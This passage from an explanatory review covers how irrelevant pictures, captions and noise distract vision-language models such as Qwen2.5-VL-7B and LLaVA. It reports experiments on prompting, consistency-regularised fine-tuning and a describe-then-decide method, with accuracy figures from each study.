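Prompts seem to be a poor remedy. Cai and colleagues asked models to work through what information the image provides, what the question is, and whether anything is misleading. With an unrelated photo, this prompt lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on OpenBookQA from 77.5% to 68.8%. It lowered accuracy almost as much with random pixels, so the prompt itself was bad for the model. They also read the reasoning of R1-OneVision-7B, a version of the same model trained to reason. In many cases it treated the irrelevant input as evidence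 and wrote long, hallucinated interpretations of it that affected the final answer. These cases are the closest the experiments come to showing a description displacing an answer, but Cai and colleagues didn't count them.

Training works better. Huynh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 12,708 questions, each with zero, one, two, four and eight extra pictures. Write p₀ for the probabilities that the model gives to the options with only the relevant picture, and p_N for those with N extra pictures. Training minimised

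answer loss + (λ/4) · [KL(p₀ ‖ p₁) + KL(p₀ ‖ p₂) + KL(p₀ ‖ p₄) + KL(p₀ ‖ p₈)]

The answer loss is the usual training loss. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. If the model gives four options 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% without extra pictures, and 30%, 50%, 10% and 10% with them, the divergence is about 0.62 bits. Training treats p₀ as fixed, so it pulls the distracted answer towards the undistracted one. λ sets how much this consistency counts.

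The best setting, λ = 1, raised accuracy with five extra pictures by about 16 points. These figures count a question as correct only if the model is right in every order of the options:

| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No extra pictures | Five extra pictures | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.7% | 51.4% | 19.3 |
| Trained on the same data, no consistency term | 72.0% | 64.1% | 7.9 |
| Trained with the consistency term | 74.8% | 67.0% | 7.8 |

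Nearly 13 of the 16 points came from training on questions with extra pictures, and only about three came from the consistency term. Adding five extra pictures lowered accuracy by almost the same amount with and without the term, so it didn't make the model less sensitive to them. The term raised accuracy by about three points whether or not the extra pictures were present. After training, attention from the question's words to the extra pictures fell in the middle layers, even without the term.

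Cai and colleagues used a similar method on written questions as well as pictures. They trained models on questions with and without irrelevant input, and penalised differences between the resulting probabilities. They also made small changes to the vectors of the irrelevant input, chosen to push the model towards wrong answers. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the gap between OpenBookQA accuracy with random pixels and with an unrelated photo shrank from 8.4 points to 1.2. The gap between accuracy with random pixels and with an app screenshot, a kind of picture not in the training data, shrank from 16.6 points to 0.2.

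The training data included OpenBookQA questions, so ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions the models had not trained on, is a better test. The accuracy gap between random pixels and a screenshot on ARC-Challenge fell from 6.0 points to 1.5, although accuracy with random pixels also fell, from 85.6% to 84.1%. Training on ordinary questions about pictures was less effective. It roughly halved the gap between random pixels and a photo for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and left it almost unchanged for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

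Penalising inconsistent answers during training can help a great deal when the irrelevant input is misleading. On Mini-ImageNet photos paired with false sentences about them, InstructBLIP-7B's accuracy rose from 13.6% to 38.2% after training on disturbed examples, and to 98.5% when training also penalised inconsistent answers.

A model could also become consistent by ignoring one input. To prevent this, Cai and colleagues mixed in questions that need both the picture and the text, and left the vectors of both inputs undisturbed for those questions. When they instead disturbed all the inputs for LLaVA-1.5-7B, its accuracy on ordinary picture questions dropped from 66.8% to 61.5%, below the 63.8% it had before this training.

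Zhou and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter on their verified questions and applied it at half strength. The adapter cut distraction by an average of 51% on new questions of the same kind, 47% on the questions with tempting captions and 29% on the harder set, with almost no loss of accuracy on standard tests. But these figures cover only cases where captions interfere with answers about pictures. In training, the questions about pictures often came with no caption or a false one, which taught the models to rely less on text. The questions about text always came with their own captions and pictures, and Zhou and colleagues added a penalty to keep the models' answers to them close to the original answers.

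They also tested the reverse, whether pictures disturb text answers, but only for two of the models. The distraction rate rose from 2.0% to 2.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 3.0% to 5.4% for LLaVA-NeXT-8B. LLaVA-NeXT-8B's 2.4-point increase is larger than its benefit on picture questions from the same set, which was less than one point. To stop pictures from interfering with text answers, a builder would have to change the training so that the irrelevant input is sometimes a picture, as Cai and colleagues did.

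### Taking the picture away

The remaining experiment removes the relevant picture after the model has described it. *Describe, Don't Decide* (Wu and Latecki, 2026) tested eight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 670 questions about whether two things in a photo, such as a frisbee and a dress, have the same colour or material.

The researchers first asked each question directly. They then asked about one object at a time ("What is the color of the frisbee?") and compared the two short answers by a fixed rule, so that "white" and "red" meant "different". When a model's direct answer was wrong, its two descriptions gave the right answer 66.3% of the time. In those cases, the model had identified the colours correctly but still answered the direct question wrongly.

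They then wrote the two descriptions into the prompt and asked the original question again. Accuracy rose by 6.8 points over the direct answer with the photo still there, and by 15.0 points, to 88.1%, without it. (These figures leave out LLaVA-1.5-7B and any question for which a model didn't give both descriptions.) When the descriptions disagreed with a model's direct answer, the model followed the descriptions 78.7% of the time with the photo and almost always without it. Compared with having no picture, accuracy was only 1.8 points lower with a plain grey picture but 8.2 points lower with the real photo. The black pictures in the earlier experiments produced the same pattern.

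Wu and Latecki conclude that the bias arises when the models decide with the picture in view. Much of the problem was a fixed tendency to answer "same" or "different". Qwen3.5-9B, for example, was right on 97.0% of the pairs that differed but only 25.6% of those that matched. Models can still decide well with the picture in view, though. As a reference point, the researchers used the test's own answers to find the best cut-off between "yes" and "no" for each kind of question. With these cut-offs, the models' direct answers, given with the picture in view, scored 83.0% on a slightly larger set of questions. The researchers' own method, which decides from the descriptions wherever it can, scored 83.2%.

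They also, in effect, ran one half of the two-way check by keeping the photo fixed and changing one word of the question. If the answer to "Are they the same color?" is yes, the answer to "Are they different colors?" should be no. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the same answer to both versions 91.6% of the time, while the other seven models did so 22.8% of the time on average. LLaVA-1.5-7B was evidently paying almost no attention to the word that reversed the question. But it still replied "yes" or "no", which means it was using the question's form, so these answers are not image-dominated.

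Describing a picture can therefore help a model answer a question about it, so a response that begins with a description isn't necessarily a failure. But the descriptions that helped were one- or two-word answers to specific questions, and the model had to follow an instruction to give them. When the models wrote their descriptions and then answered in the same reply, accuracy rose by only 0.1 points. General captions of the whole picture didn't help, with or without the photo. Even when a model had 512 tokens to write a caption, it mentioned both things in the question only 34 to 51% of the time.
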